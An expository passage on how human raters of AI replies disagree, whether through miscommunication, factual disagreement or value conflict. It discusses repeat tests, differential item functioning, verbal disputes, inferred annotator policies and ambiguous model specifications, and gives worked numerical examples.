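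Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters would improve a reward model, and they advise developers to review flagged raters before excluding them. Excluding raters would be safer if the ratio were calculated from repeated items rather than from different prompts about the same theme.

### Objections to repeat testing

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some inconsistencies are systematic, in response to the objection that inconsistencies average out when enough people rate each item. Their three pairs of equivalent prompts partly support this. Average harm scores were almost identical for two of the pairs, even though many individuals had changed their answers. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 80 and 65, and recruiting more raters would not remove a gap caused by the wording.

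An alternative is to handle inconsistency with a better statistical model that estimates how noisy each rater or item is. The researchers accept that such models could help, but argue that using a single noise estimate would not distinguish answers that contain no information about values from answers that depend on the wording. They also argue that inconsistent raters lean towards permissive judgments, which ordinary noise would not cause. This second argument is weaker because it relies on the ratio within themes.

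They also consider whether inattention explains all the inconsistencies, but these persisted among raters who passed attention checks and depended on the content and wording of the prompts. They think training on checkable tasks could make human preferences less important, but note that safety training and evaluation still depend on people's judgments. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect finished models.

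Repeating items adds little to the cost of a study. In their example, five raters each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 per judgment, which costs $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgments and $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, each separated from its first appearance by at least 20 other items. Testing different wordings takes more work because someone has to write versions that mean the same thing.

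### When a steady rater answers a different question

If one rater always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", both will pass every repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency tests can't detect this kind of miscommunication.

A question has *measurement invariance* if it works the same way for different groups of people. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) tested this for hate speech ratings by checking whether answers to several questions were related in the same way across groups. These relationships differed with raters' age and personality, but according to the study, this doesn't directly show how their beliefs about hate speech differ.

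*Differential item functioning* (DIF) occurs when a single item breaks this rule. Wyman and Zhang (2026), in *Consensus Among Differential Item Functioning Effect Size Measures*, define it as

P(X = 1 | F, θ) ≠ P(X = 1 | R, θ)

Here X = 1 is a particular answer, F and R are two groups, and θ is the trait the questions are meant to measure. An item has DIF if members of the two groups with the same θ differ in how likely they are to give that answer. A difference in the trait itself is called *impact*. On a mathematics test, one group may do better on a question because it knows more mathematics, which is impact. A question that involves the rules of cricket may have DIF, because people who know the game may do better on it than equally good mathematicians who don't.

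### A worked example

Suppose 120 raters from country X and 120 from country Y each judge ten pairs of replies to users who have said something false. In each pair, one reply corrects the user and the other changes the subject. Nine of the falsehoods are about everyday history or geography. In the tenth, the user says the Earth is 6,000 years old, as their religion teaches. The number of corrections a rater chooses in the first nine pairs serves as θ, their general willingness to correct people. The table gives invented results for the tenth pair.

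| Corrections chosen in the other nine pairs | Raters in X | Choose correction in the tenth | Raters in Y | Choose correction in the tenth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–3 | 20 | 5 (25%) | 60 | 6 (10%) |
| 4–6 | 40 | 20 (50%) | 40 | 10 (25%) |
| 7–9 | 60 | 45 (75%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| **Total** | **120** | **70 (58%)** | **120** | **26 (22%)** |

Part of the gap between 58% and 22% is impact, since raters in Y chose fewer corrections in the other nine pairs too. If they had answered the tenth pair as raters in X with similar scores did, 50 of them (42%) would have chosen the correction. Only 26 (22%) did, and that difference of 20 percentage points is DIF.

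*A Comparative Study of the Bias Correction Methods for Differential Item Functioning* describes a common test that fits three logistic regressions to the answers. P is the chance that a rater chooses the correction in the tenth pair, logit P is ln(P / (1 − P)), and G is 0 for country X and 1 for country Y.

- Model 1: logit P = β₁ + β₂θ
- Model 2: logit P = β₁ + β₂θ + β₃G
- Model 3: logit P = β₁ + β₂θ + β₃G + β₄θG

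If model 2 fits significantly better than model 1, the item has *uniform* DIF, which means the group difference is the same at every level of θ. If model 3 fits significantly better than model 2, the difference depends on θ and the DIF is *nonuniform*. The same three steps work for ordered rating scales, and *No impact of Asian ethnicity on EORTC QLQ-C30 scores* applies them to a questionnaire about patients' quality of life.

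With the three score bands coded as 0, 1 and 2, model 2 fits the table exactly when β₁ = −1.10, β₂ = 1.10 and β₃ = −1.10. Since e^−1.10 is about 1/3, the odds of choosing the correction are about a third as high for raters in Y as for the other raters at every level of θ. Twice the difference between the log-likelihoods of models 1 and 2 is 12.1. Without DIF, it would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the result is significant. Model 3 can't improve on model 2's exact fit, so the DIF is uniform.

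With enough raters, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so Wyman and Zhang urge researchers to also report the size of the difference. One measure of size is how much adding the group term raises the model's pseudo-R², a score for how well the model fits. *Extending the PROMIS item bank*, which tests a health questionnaire, uses a rise of 2% as its cut-off. In the example, the rise is about 3.8 percentage points.

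### Why differential item functioning can reflect values

The test can't show why the two countries differ on the tenth pair. A poor translation might have made the correction sound like mockery in Y. Or raters there might have understood both replies and believed that a chatbot should leave religious teachings alone. Either would produce the same table, but only the poor translation would be miscommunication.

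But θ measures a general willingness to correct people, and respect for religion is a separate value. Raters matched on one value can still differ on others that might affect an item. *Performance differences with and without differential item functioning*, a study of a university admission test in Saudi Arabia, similarly distinguishes DIF, a statistical property of an item, from bias, a theoretical explanation for it. Finding DIF isn't enough to establish bias. If a developer deleted every item with DIF, the remaining data might look cleaner because some of the value conflicts were gone.

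The test can also miss miscommunication. Suppose raters in Y took "better" to mean "kinder" in all ten pairs. They would choose few corrections, and because no single pair would stand out, their low scores would look like a real difference in willingness to correct people. To detect this, the developer needs some comparison questions that don't depend on the ambiguous word, such as which reply tells the user that they are wrong.

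Sachdeva and Boudol had a better starting point because human raters had already calibrated their ten questions about hateful comments. They tested each question with each of nine AI raters, and 30 of the 90 combinations differed significantly from what the rater's general strictness predicted. The models were unexpectedly ready to call a comment hate speech, but generally reluctant to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. After examining the largest differences, the researchers concluded that the models read the severe terms more literally than people did and applied the general label more broadly. This suggests that the models and people interpreted the questions differently, although the researchers had to read the comments to see it.

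The AI raters also agreed closely on some questions whose rating scales did not work as intended, so high agreement does not guarantee that a scale works. For the question about violence, agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect, but the answer options did not line up in order from least to most hateful.

DIF analysis compares groups that the developer has already identified, such as countries or age groups. If raters who read "helpful" as "informative" are scattered across all of these groups, as they may be, comparing the groups won't reveal the problem. Interviews can help, because raters can explain what they took a question to mean. When there are too many raters to interview, a developer can try to infer each rater's reading of the rules from their labels.

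## Working out how each rater reads the rules

Raters who misread a rule seldom ask about it, because people tend to assume that others use words the way they do. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied this assumption using questions about common animals and well-known politicians. They asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or politician, answered each twice, and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree.

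People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. After allowing for the answers that changed, the researchers sorted people by their patterns of answers into 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Two random people had a 14% to 70% chance of being in the same group for an animal, and a 13% to 33% chance for a politician. They also report that agreement between people averaged 50% and was as low as 33% for some words. The 33% figure can't be a simple share of matching answers, because random pairs of people choosing between two options agree at least about half the time.

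Participants were mostly unaware of these differences. They usually expected about two-thirds of other people to agree with them, whatever the real number was. Most of them thought they were in the majority even when almost nobody shared their answer.

People who define "finch" the same way may still give different answers, since one may be comparing body shapes and another habitats. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the number of groups was similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that the people who disagreed may have the same idea of seals but different ideas of gracefulness. Either possibility should worry a developer whose instructions rely on words like "harmful", which is at least as open to interpretation as "graceful".

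### Banning the disputed word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People who agree about every movement can still argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel, because he passes to the north, east, south and west of it but is never behind it.

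Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to define the word:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its obvious synonyms.
2. Ask both sides to state something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute.
3. If they can, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can discuss the new statement instead. If they can't, it probably was.

Suppose a chatbot suggests tea to a user with a cough. One rater calls the reply harmful and another doesn't. A developer asks them to explain their views again without using the words "harmful", "unsafe" or "dangerous". The table shows three things they might say.

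| What the raters say without the word | Cause of the disagreement |
|---|---|
| Both expect a few users to put off seeing a doctor, and both would allow the reply. One had used "harmful" for any risk, the other only for likely injury. | Miscommunication |
| One expects many users to put off seeing a doctor, and the other expects almost none. | Factual disagreement |
| Both expect a few users to put off seeing a doctor, but only one would allow the reply. | Value conflict |

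The same test can expose false agreement. Two raters may both call the reply harmful, one because it could delay treatment and the other because they think a chatbot should never give medical advice. They would disagree about a reply that told the user to see a doctor at once.

The raters in the last row could express their disagreement only because they could still talk about what the chatbot should do. If the developer had also banned "should", "acceptable" and "right", they might have had no words left to express it. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion, and points out that it doesn't make a moral dispute verbal.

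He also notes that some verbal disputes matter. Whether people count an act as "torture" can change how they treat it, even if a philosopher could distinguish two senses of the word. "Harmful" can matter in the same way in a safety policy, because the developer may use that label to choose which replies to train the model to avoid. In the first row of the table, the developer could train the model to avoid a reply that both raters would allow, because one of them labeled it harmful. The developer still has to choose a definition, and that can be a choice about values, as with "a sense of brotherhood".

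Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that people should declare a merely verbal dispute over. A developer who too quickly judges a dispute to be verbal may therefore close a real conflict without deciding it. *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* argues that Chalmers wrongly assumes we control what our words mean. Raters might lack this control in practice. A rater who has agreed to use "harmful" only for likely injury may slip back into the old meaning after a few hundred items.

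### Inferring a rater's rules from labels

Chalmers's test requires a conversation about each dispute, which is a lot of work when thousands of items are in dispute. Asking every rater for written reasons is also a lot of work, and psychological research cited by Oesterling and colleagues shows that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues developed *Annotator Policy Models*, which use only the labels that raters have already given. The method has four steps.

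1. A language model reads a safety dataset and lists the words and phrases that seem relevant to safety. The researchers remove near-duplicates and group related items, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". Their main list has 483 concepts.
2. Software marks which concepts are present in each text, about ten on average.
3. The researchers fit a small, readable model to each rater's labels, which predicts "safe" or "unsafe" from the concepts.
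4. They compare two raters by listing the rules or concepts that only one rater's model uses.

One version of the model is a list of rules, each requiring one or more concepts to be present. It classifies a text as unsafe if any rule matches. When the researchers fitted this version to labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, one rule was "weaponry" and another was "substances" together with "drug consumption methods".

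The other version gives each concept a weight:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))), with every w ≥ 0

Here x is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and b is a starting value, normally negative, that makes "safe" the default. For GPT-4o, "weaponry" had the largest weight (1.33), followed by "substances" (1.19).

In both versions, a concept can only make a text look less safe. The researchers argue that listing what makes a text unsafe is easier than listing everything that makes it safe. But some raters may think a warning or a fictional setting excuses a dangerous passage. The model can represent their view only if the list includes a concept for the absence of that feature, such as "gives no warning".

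The concepts are supposed to describe what a text contains and leave its interpretation to the raters, but some of them already include an interpretation. The fitted models use "offensive content", "manipulation" and "harm", so they rely on the software's classification of what is offensive. If two raters have different ideas of offensiveness, their models may wrongly suggest that they disagree about whether offensive text is unsafe.

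### Three checks on the inferred rules

Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on five language models acting as raters. The rule lists correctly predicted 71% to 83% of the models' labels on texts about drugs and weapons, and 76% to 80% on a second dataset. They were less accurate on texts that a rater considered unsafe, identifying 47% to 78% of them in the first dataset and 48% to 62% in the second.

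Any two of these raters disagreed on only 10% to 20% of texts, while a rule list gets 17% to 29% of one rater's labels wrong. The lists' errors are therefore about as common as the disagreements they are meant to explain, and often more common, so some differences between two lists may come from imperfect fitting rather than from the raters.

In the second test, the researchers created two artificial raters by giving GPT-4o extra instructions to treat weapons as safe ("Alice") or drugs as safe ("Bob"). The method recovered both policies from the labels. The concepts found only in Alice's model were about drugs, and those found only in Bob's were about weapons. This shows that the comparison can work, but the two policies were very different and matched concepts already on the list. Two people's readings of "harmful" would usually differ in less clear-cut ways.

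For the third test, GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that had led a model to call them unsafe. If those concepts also mattered to the rater, the rater's label should change. It did for a large proportion of the texts, and the fitted models matched the raters' new labels in most cases. However, one edit changed instructions for shipping a bomb into instructions for shipping a gift. Almost any rater would call the new version safe, so such edits reveal little about how one rater's policy differs from others'. In other cases, GPT-4o only added a note that the text was fiction.

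### 350 conversations and 123 people

The researchers then applied the method to DICES, the dataset that includes the flat-Earth conversation discussed earlier. In DICES, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users try to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour. Safety experts provided a reference label for each conversation. For this dataset, the researchers added concepts about what each side does, such as "user: asks for advice" and "model: changing the subject".

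They fitted a rule list to each person's labels and compared it with a list fitted to the experts' labels. The table gives the three patterns they describe. Its last column adds another explanation that would fit the same labels.

| What some raters labelled unsafe | Researchers' explanation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which only the user behaved harmfully | Raters misunderstood which text to judge | They think a chatbot should end such a conversation |
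| Replies that changed the subject | The policy doesn't settle whether deflection is enough | They expect users to take silence as agreement |
| Follow-up questions about a harmful topic | The policy doesn't cover this case clearly | They expect the questions to draw users further in |

The first explanation is the most convincing because the task was explicitly about the chatbot's response, but a developer would still need to ask the raters before treating their labels as mistakes. The other two patterns could easily involve values or predictions as well as unclear wording. The experts had labelled the response safe in the researchers' examples of all three patterns, but the researchers say the objection to deflection has merit.

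They also fitted models to the majority label within each demographic group. Only the Millennials' model contained a rule against changing the subject, and the finding about the flat-Earth conversation came from that rule. The researchers present this as a difference in values, although they had attributed a very similar objection from individual raters to an unclear policy. The labels themselves don't justify treating the two cases differently. The difference was that the researchers compared individual raters with experts, but compared Millennials with another age group.

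The difference between education groups is even harder to interpret. A rule found only in the model for college-educated raters matched a conversation in which the chatbot's reply, about tea for a cough, could pass for medical advice. These raters labelled it unsafe, while people with a high school education or less labelled it safe. But the rule required four concepts together, including the chatbot refusing to answer or comply, which is an odd description of a reply that offers a remedy. The rule therefore matches the conversation without believably explaining why these raters objected to it. With only 350 conversations, a four-part rule may also match very few others.

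To check whether a group's distinctive rules account for its distinctive labels, the researchers calculate a *unique rule contribution* (URC). For groups A and B, it is

URC(A, B) = M / N

where N is the number of conversations that A labels unsafe and B labels safe. M counts how many of those match a rule found only in A's model and match none of the rules that both models contain. Suppose N is 40. Rules found only in A's model match 22 of the 40 conversations, but shared rules also match four of those 22. The URC is then 18/40, or 0.45. A score of 0 means that A's distinctive rules explain none of these disagreements, and a score of 1 means that they account for all of them.

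The researchers conclude that distinctive rules match mainly where groups disagree. The URC alone can't establish this, because it excludes the conversations on which the groups agree. If A's distinctive rules also matched 45% of those, they would not explain the disagreement. Reporting the percentage of matches for both kinds of conversation would help.

Most groups had distinctive rules that flagged conversations the overall majority had labelled safe. The researchers suggest adding these rules to the majority's list so that every group's concerns count. Since the rules can only label conversations unsafe, the combined list would be at least as strict as the original, and would not help people who think the majority is already too cautious.

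Oesterling and colleagues concede that their method reveals what raters disagree about but not why. They suggest that raters may have different values, assess risks differently or draw on different experiences, and recommend collecting explanations to find out. The method can still reduce the number of interviews needed. A developer could interview only the raters whose lists include a rule against deflection, and ask them to explain, without using the word "unsafe", what the chatbot should have done and what would have happened next.

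### Principles with several reasonable readings

Differences in interpretation may also come from the written principles. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues tested 56 principles from the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They reworded each principle as a requirement and had five language models judge, yes or no, whether replies from 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the principles, at least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations.

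The researchers measure disagreement with entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of judges who give answer y. D is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 for a 4–1 split, and 0.97 for a 3–2 split.

For two principles, at least one model dissented on more than 85% of conversations. Under one of these principles, replies should "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things. Many everyday replies, such as a recipe or a piece of code, neither recognize nor deny such a right. The judges had no "not applicable" option, so some may have passed these replies while others failed them. He and colleagues point out that constitutional AI doesn't normally check whether a principle applies to the case at hand.

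Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They gave a single model 12 strategies for reading a rule, adapted from the ways courts interpret laws. A narrow reading, for example, stays close to the wording, while a broad one follows the rule's purpose. The equality principle was among the most stable of the 56 principles, with an average disagreement of at most 0.029. So the five models' disagreement about it probably had little to do with how narrowly or broadly they read it. A sentence explaining what to do with irrelevant conversations might remove much of that disagreement.

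Giving all five judges the same reading strategy usually made them agree more, but the best strategy depended on the principle. Most strategies helped with a principle about not making assumptions about the user. For a principle that required replies to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", only one of the 12 strategies reduced disagreement overall. The others created more disagreement in settled cases than they removed from disputed ones.

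### Rewriting a principle until judges agree

He and colleagues also had a language model rewrite five of the principles on which the 12 readings disagreed most. They rewarded it for wording that produced the same judgment under every reading and for staying close to the original text. They then tested the new versions on 5,000 conversations. The table shows both versions of each principle in shortened form.

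| Original principle | Revised principle | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
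| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people compared the old and new versions, and most thought these revisions had largely kept the original meaning. But the first revision replaces a duty to oppose cruelty with a duty not to endorse it. Suppose a user asks about the Roman economy, and the chatbot describes slave labour without comment. The reply arguably breaks the original principle but clearly satisfies the new one. Judges can agree more easily because the revised principle requires less. Someone who thinks a chatbot should condemn slavery whenever it comes up has lost a dispute about values, although the rewriting was only meant to make the principle clearer.

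The researchers acknowledge that revising a rule can change its meaning, and that consistent judgments may still differ from what the rule's writer intended. In one obvious failure, a simpler method turned the principle about long-term risks into a requirement to include a song or rhyme that promotes safety. That method showed the rewriting model examples of disputed conversations and did not reward it for staying close to the original. Subtler changes are more dangerous, because a developer who looks only at the agreement score would count them as successes.

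### Ambiguities and contradictions in a model specification

Clearer wording can't resolve a contradiction between two principles. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for both contradictions and ambiguities using requests that force a model to choose between two values. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote a request for each pair, plus two versions in which the user clearly favours one side. Removing failed attempts left more than 410,000 requests.

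Twelve models from four companies answered the questions. Another model scored each answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. They counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement.

They then asked whether five OpenAI models had followed the April 2025 version of OpenAI's model specification. Three models from different companies judged the answers by majority vote, and an answer failed if they found it non-compliant or couldn't tell. Each row of the table is based on 1,000 requests.

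| Requests | At least one OpenAI model fails | All five fail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The researchers are most interested in the last column. If five models respond very differently and all fail, it is reasonable to suspect that no response could satisfy the specification, though difficult requests could also cause both the disagreement and the failures. For about 95% of the requests in the bottom row, the judges accepted at least one answer. Disagreement among models is therefore a good way to choose which requests a person should read, but weaker evidence that the specification is at fault.

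The results also depend heavily on who judges. On the requests where OpenAI models disagreed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time when the judges' majority vote decided, and 49.4% of the time when a single judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and the researchers found that most of their disagreements came from different interpretations of the principles rather than oversights.

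Zhang, Sleight and colleagues separated two kinds of problem by reading the requests. In one example, a user asks for information that could be dangerous but could also serve legitimate research. Providing it breaks the specification's safety restrictions, and refusing breaks the instruction to "assume best intentions". Defining either phrase more precisely might settle some of these cases. In the rest, someone has to decide which principle takes priority, as constitutions do when they place federal law above state law. Public input on written principles can also introduce such contradictions, since people may want opposite things.

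Other requests exposed ambiguity in the specification. A parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college, and the chatbot supplied one. OpenAI's o3, acting as a judge, accepted the answer because it contained no false statements. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it because leaving out two well-established theories did not meet the specification's standard of factual accuracy.

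Chalmers's test suggests that the judges disagree about more than whether an omission can make an answer inaccurate. If they avoided the word "accurate", both could agree that every statement in the curriculum is true and that it omits two important theories. They could still disagree about whether a chatbot should help parents keep those theories from their children. They might also disagree about whether the children would be ready for college, a question that evidence could help answer.

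## Separating disagreement about facts from disagreement about values

A rater who approves or rejects the homeschool curriculum answers both a factual question and a question of values with one click. Many other choices between replies also combine the two, because raters consider what a reply is likely to do and how much they care about that result.

Suppose raters again choose between correcting a user's false belief and changing the subject. Each rater thinks the correction has a probability p of working and values success at v. The correction also annoys the user, which every rater values at −0.5. A rater chooses the correction if p × v is greater than 0.5.

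Ines thinks corrections usually work but cares only moderately about the result, so her expected benefit is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Omar thinks they rarely work but cares three times as much, so his is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. They make the same choice, and would do so no matter how annoying the correction was. The table adds two raters who prefer to change the subject. Its last two columns show what each rater would choose if they accepted a particular chance of success.

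| Rater | p | v | p × v | Choice | Choice at a 30% chance | Choice at a 90% chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | Correct | Change subject | Correct |
| Omar | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Ruth | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | Change subject | Change subject | Correct |
| Tom | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.3 | Change subject | Change subject | Change subject |

Ines and Ruth share the same values and disagree only about whether corrections work, while Ines and Tom have the same expectations and disagree only about how much success matters. Both disputes appear in the preference data as one vote against one.

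### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this problem. They describe a person by two things. One is a reward function R, which represents what the person wants. The other is a planner F, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases, mental limits and false beliefs. Together they produce the person's policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

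F(R) = π

An observer sees a person's policy π and tries to infer their reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. One such planner ignores R and always outputs π. Even someone who could predict everything a person would ever do couldn't rule out any reward function without making assumptions about the planner. An AI system that acts on a guess could therefore do great damage. Whatever it does, there is a possible reward function under which it falls short of the best achievable reward by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

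An observer can't rule out absurd explanations of a person's behavior just by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, one of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and merely follows the policy. Another is that the person wants to avoid every action they take and fails each time. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from one that reverses both the wants and the planner. For example, a rater who chooses corrections might want users to know the truth and think corrections help, or might want users to stay deceived and think corrections backfire.

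These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. The researchers also argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. They don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and when they are mistaken, so they must share some assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. One example is a developer's assumption that raters don't want users to stay deceived.

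### Two questions that separate beliefs from values

A developer can ask raters for a forecast, such as how many of 100 users would give up the false belief after each reply. Ines's forecast would match Tom's but differ greatly from Ruth's. But a forecast and a single choice only set a limit on how much a rater values success. The developer could infer only that Ines values it at more than 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56, and Omar at more than 1.67.

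The other approach is to tell raters which facts to assume and ask them to choose again, as in the last two columns of the table. Ines and Ruth agree at both levels, so their dispute was factual. Ines and Tom agree at 30% but not at 90%, so a developer who tried only the lower figure would miss their value conflict. Asking about several levels shows where a rater switches, which is at 0.5 / v and doesn't depend on what the rater believes about real users. Ines and Ruth switch at 50% and Omar at about 17%, while Tom would not choose the correction even if it always worked.

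Some raters won't switch because their view doesn't depend on consequences. Someone who thinks a chatbot must never leave a falsehood uncorrected would choose the correction even if it never worked.

Raters asked for forecasts may skew them to support the reply they already like, and raters asked to assume certain facts may not really accept them. Answers are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them too. The developer still has to assume that raters mean what they say, but that is a much weaker assumption than assuming they all expect the same consequences.

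### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Ines and Omar vote the same way, so nobody would think to ask them anything. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, where people share a preference but not their reasons for it. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) argues against the common principle that society should prefer whatever all its members prefer. In Mongin's argument, each person may be rational and have good reasons, and the problem comes from how those reasons differ between people.

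Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the problem with a duel. Two gentlemen may fight at dawn or call it off. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If a gentleman's chance of winning is q, he prefers to fight when

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−5) > 0

which means that q must be above 5/6, or about 83%. In the example, both are at least 85% sure of winning, so both want the duel. They can't both be right. If they agreed that the chances were even, each would expect −2 from fighting and they would both stay home. Their opposite wishes and contradictory beliefs cancel out, and Gilboa and colleagues argue that society has no reason to endorse the result.

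Raters could agree in the same way. Two raters on opposite sides of a referendum might both prefer a reply that urges an undecided voter to read both campaigns' leaflets, because each is confident that the leaflets will win the voter over to their own side. A developer would record a unanimous preference for balance, although neither rater may care about it. A group's unanimous endorsement of an AI-written statement could also rest on conflicting expectations like these.

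### When values may be averaged

Economists had already proved that if society must respect every unanimous preference, it can't in general combine people's values and beliefs without making one person a dictator. Gilboa and colleagues avoid this result by counting agreement only in some cases. They call an option a *lottery* if everyone agrees on how likely each of its outcomes is. Their *restricted Pareto condition* applies only to lotteries, and requires society to be indifferent between two of them if every individual is. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's values and beliefs are separate weighted sums of the individuals':

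u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ

λ₀ = b₁λ₁ + … + bₙλₙ

u stands for a person's values, λ for the probabilities they assign to events, and 0 for society. The a's and b's are weights, and the b's must add to 1. The theorem assumes that society and all its members choose whatever has the highest expected value.

To average values in this way, a developer would need to know each rater's values separately from their beliefs, and ordinary preference data don't contain that information. Averaging beliefs and values separately can give a different result from the raters' own preferences. If the annoyance of the correction counts as 1 instead of 0.5, Ines and Omar both prefer to change the subject, because each expects a benefit of only 0.9. But their average belief (0.6) times their average value (2) is 1.2, which favours the correction. Gilboa and colleagues credit Howard Raiffa with noticing in 1968 that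 all of a group's experts may prefer one option while their average beliefs and values favour another, in which case Raiffa thought the averages were right.

That conclusion depends on the weights, which the theorem hardly restricts. Omar's numbers show that he cares three times as much about success as about annoyance, but not that his units are the same size as Ines's. If his units count for a third as much, the average value of success is 1, the average cost is about 0.67, and changing the subject wins again because 0.6 is less than 0.67. Unless the developer adds further conditions, the theorem even allows weights that ignore everyone but one person, so someone still has to decide how much each rater's values count.

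A later proposal, in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013), requires less of the developer. It accepts a unanimous preference if a single belief could justify it for everybody, whether or not anyone holds that belief. The duel fails this test because no single belief can give both gentlemen more than an 83% chance of winning. A bet on the price of oil between two people who are each sure they will win also fails. A deal between a cautious inventor and an investor passes, even if the inventor puts the chance of success at 90% and the investor puts it at 30%, because both would want the deal at either figure.

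Ines and Omar's original agreement on the correction also passes the test, because any shared belief above 50% would justify it for both of them. But if the true figure were 30% and they both knew it, they would disagree. The test therefore rejects agreements that no set of facts could support, but some agreements that pass would end if the raters knew the actual facts. Applying the test requires knowing the raters' values but not their beliefs.

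Shared beliefs can also be wrong. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the restricted Pareto condition can bind society to a preference that everyone would drop if they pooled what they knew. Two raters might each estimate a 5% chance that a remedy harms the user, one having noticed that the user takes a certain medicine and the other that the user has a liver condition. Because their forecasts match, the condition counts their agreement, but they would see a much greater danger if they shared what they had noticed. Comparing forecasts won't reveal this unless raters also explain their forecasts.

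### What raters expect the AI to be able to do

Raters have beliefs about the system they are training as well as about its users. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. A rater who prefers it may be willing to risk an accident, or may just overestimate how well the car drives. A car trained on that preference may go off the cliff if it turns out to drive poorly.

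Their model of how raters choose between two clips of behaviour has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(S₁ − S₂)))

S is the sum of how much better or worse each action in a clip is than what the agent would normally do, and α determines how consistently the rater picks the clip with the higher sum. Earlier models calculated S assuming that the agent would act perfectly afterwards, while Dandekar and colleagues assume that it will act as the rater expects.

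They also ask what raters should believe. The ideal belief is whichever one leads to the best agent that training on those clips can produce. If a rater's estimate of one action differs from the ideal estimate by δ, the loss in the trained agent's performance is at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number below 1, is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, an error of 2 points could cost up to 20. This is a limit on the damage and not a forecast of it. The proof covers clips of a single action, raters who never choose at random and a simple agent that obeys every preference.

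The researchers then simulated raters who judged an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the raters' assumption about how often it did so could be right or wrong.

| Agent's rate of random moves | Return if raters assume a perfect agent | Return if raters know the true rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
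| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs helped with the two clumsier agents, though only slightly at 30%. At 10%, the raters got a better result when they wrongly assumed the agent was perfect. The simulation gives clearer support to the claim that raters' beliefs matter than to the claim that accurate beliefs are always best.

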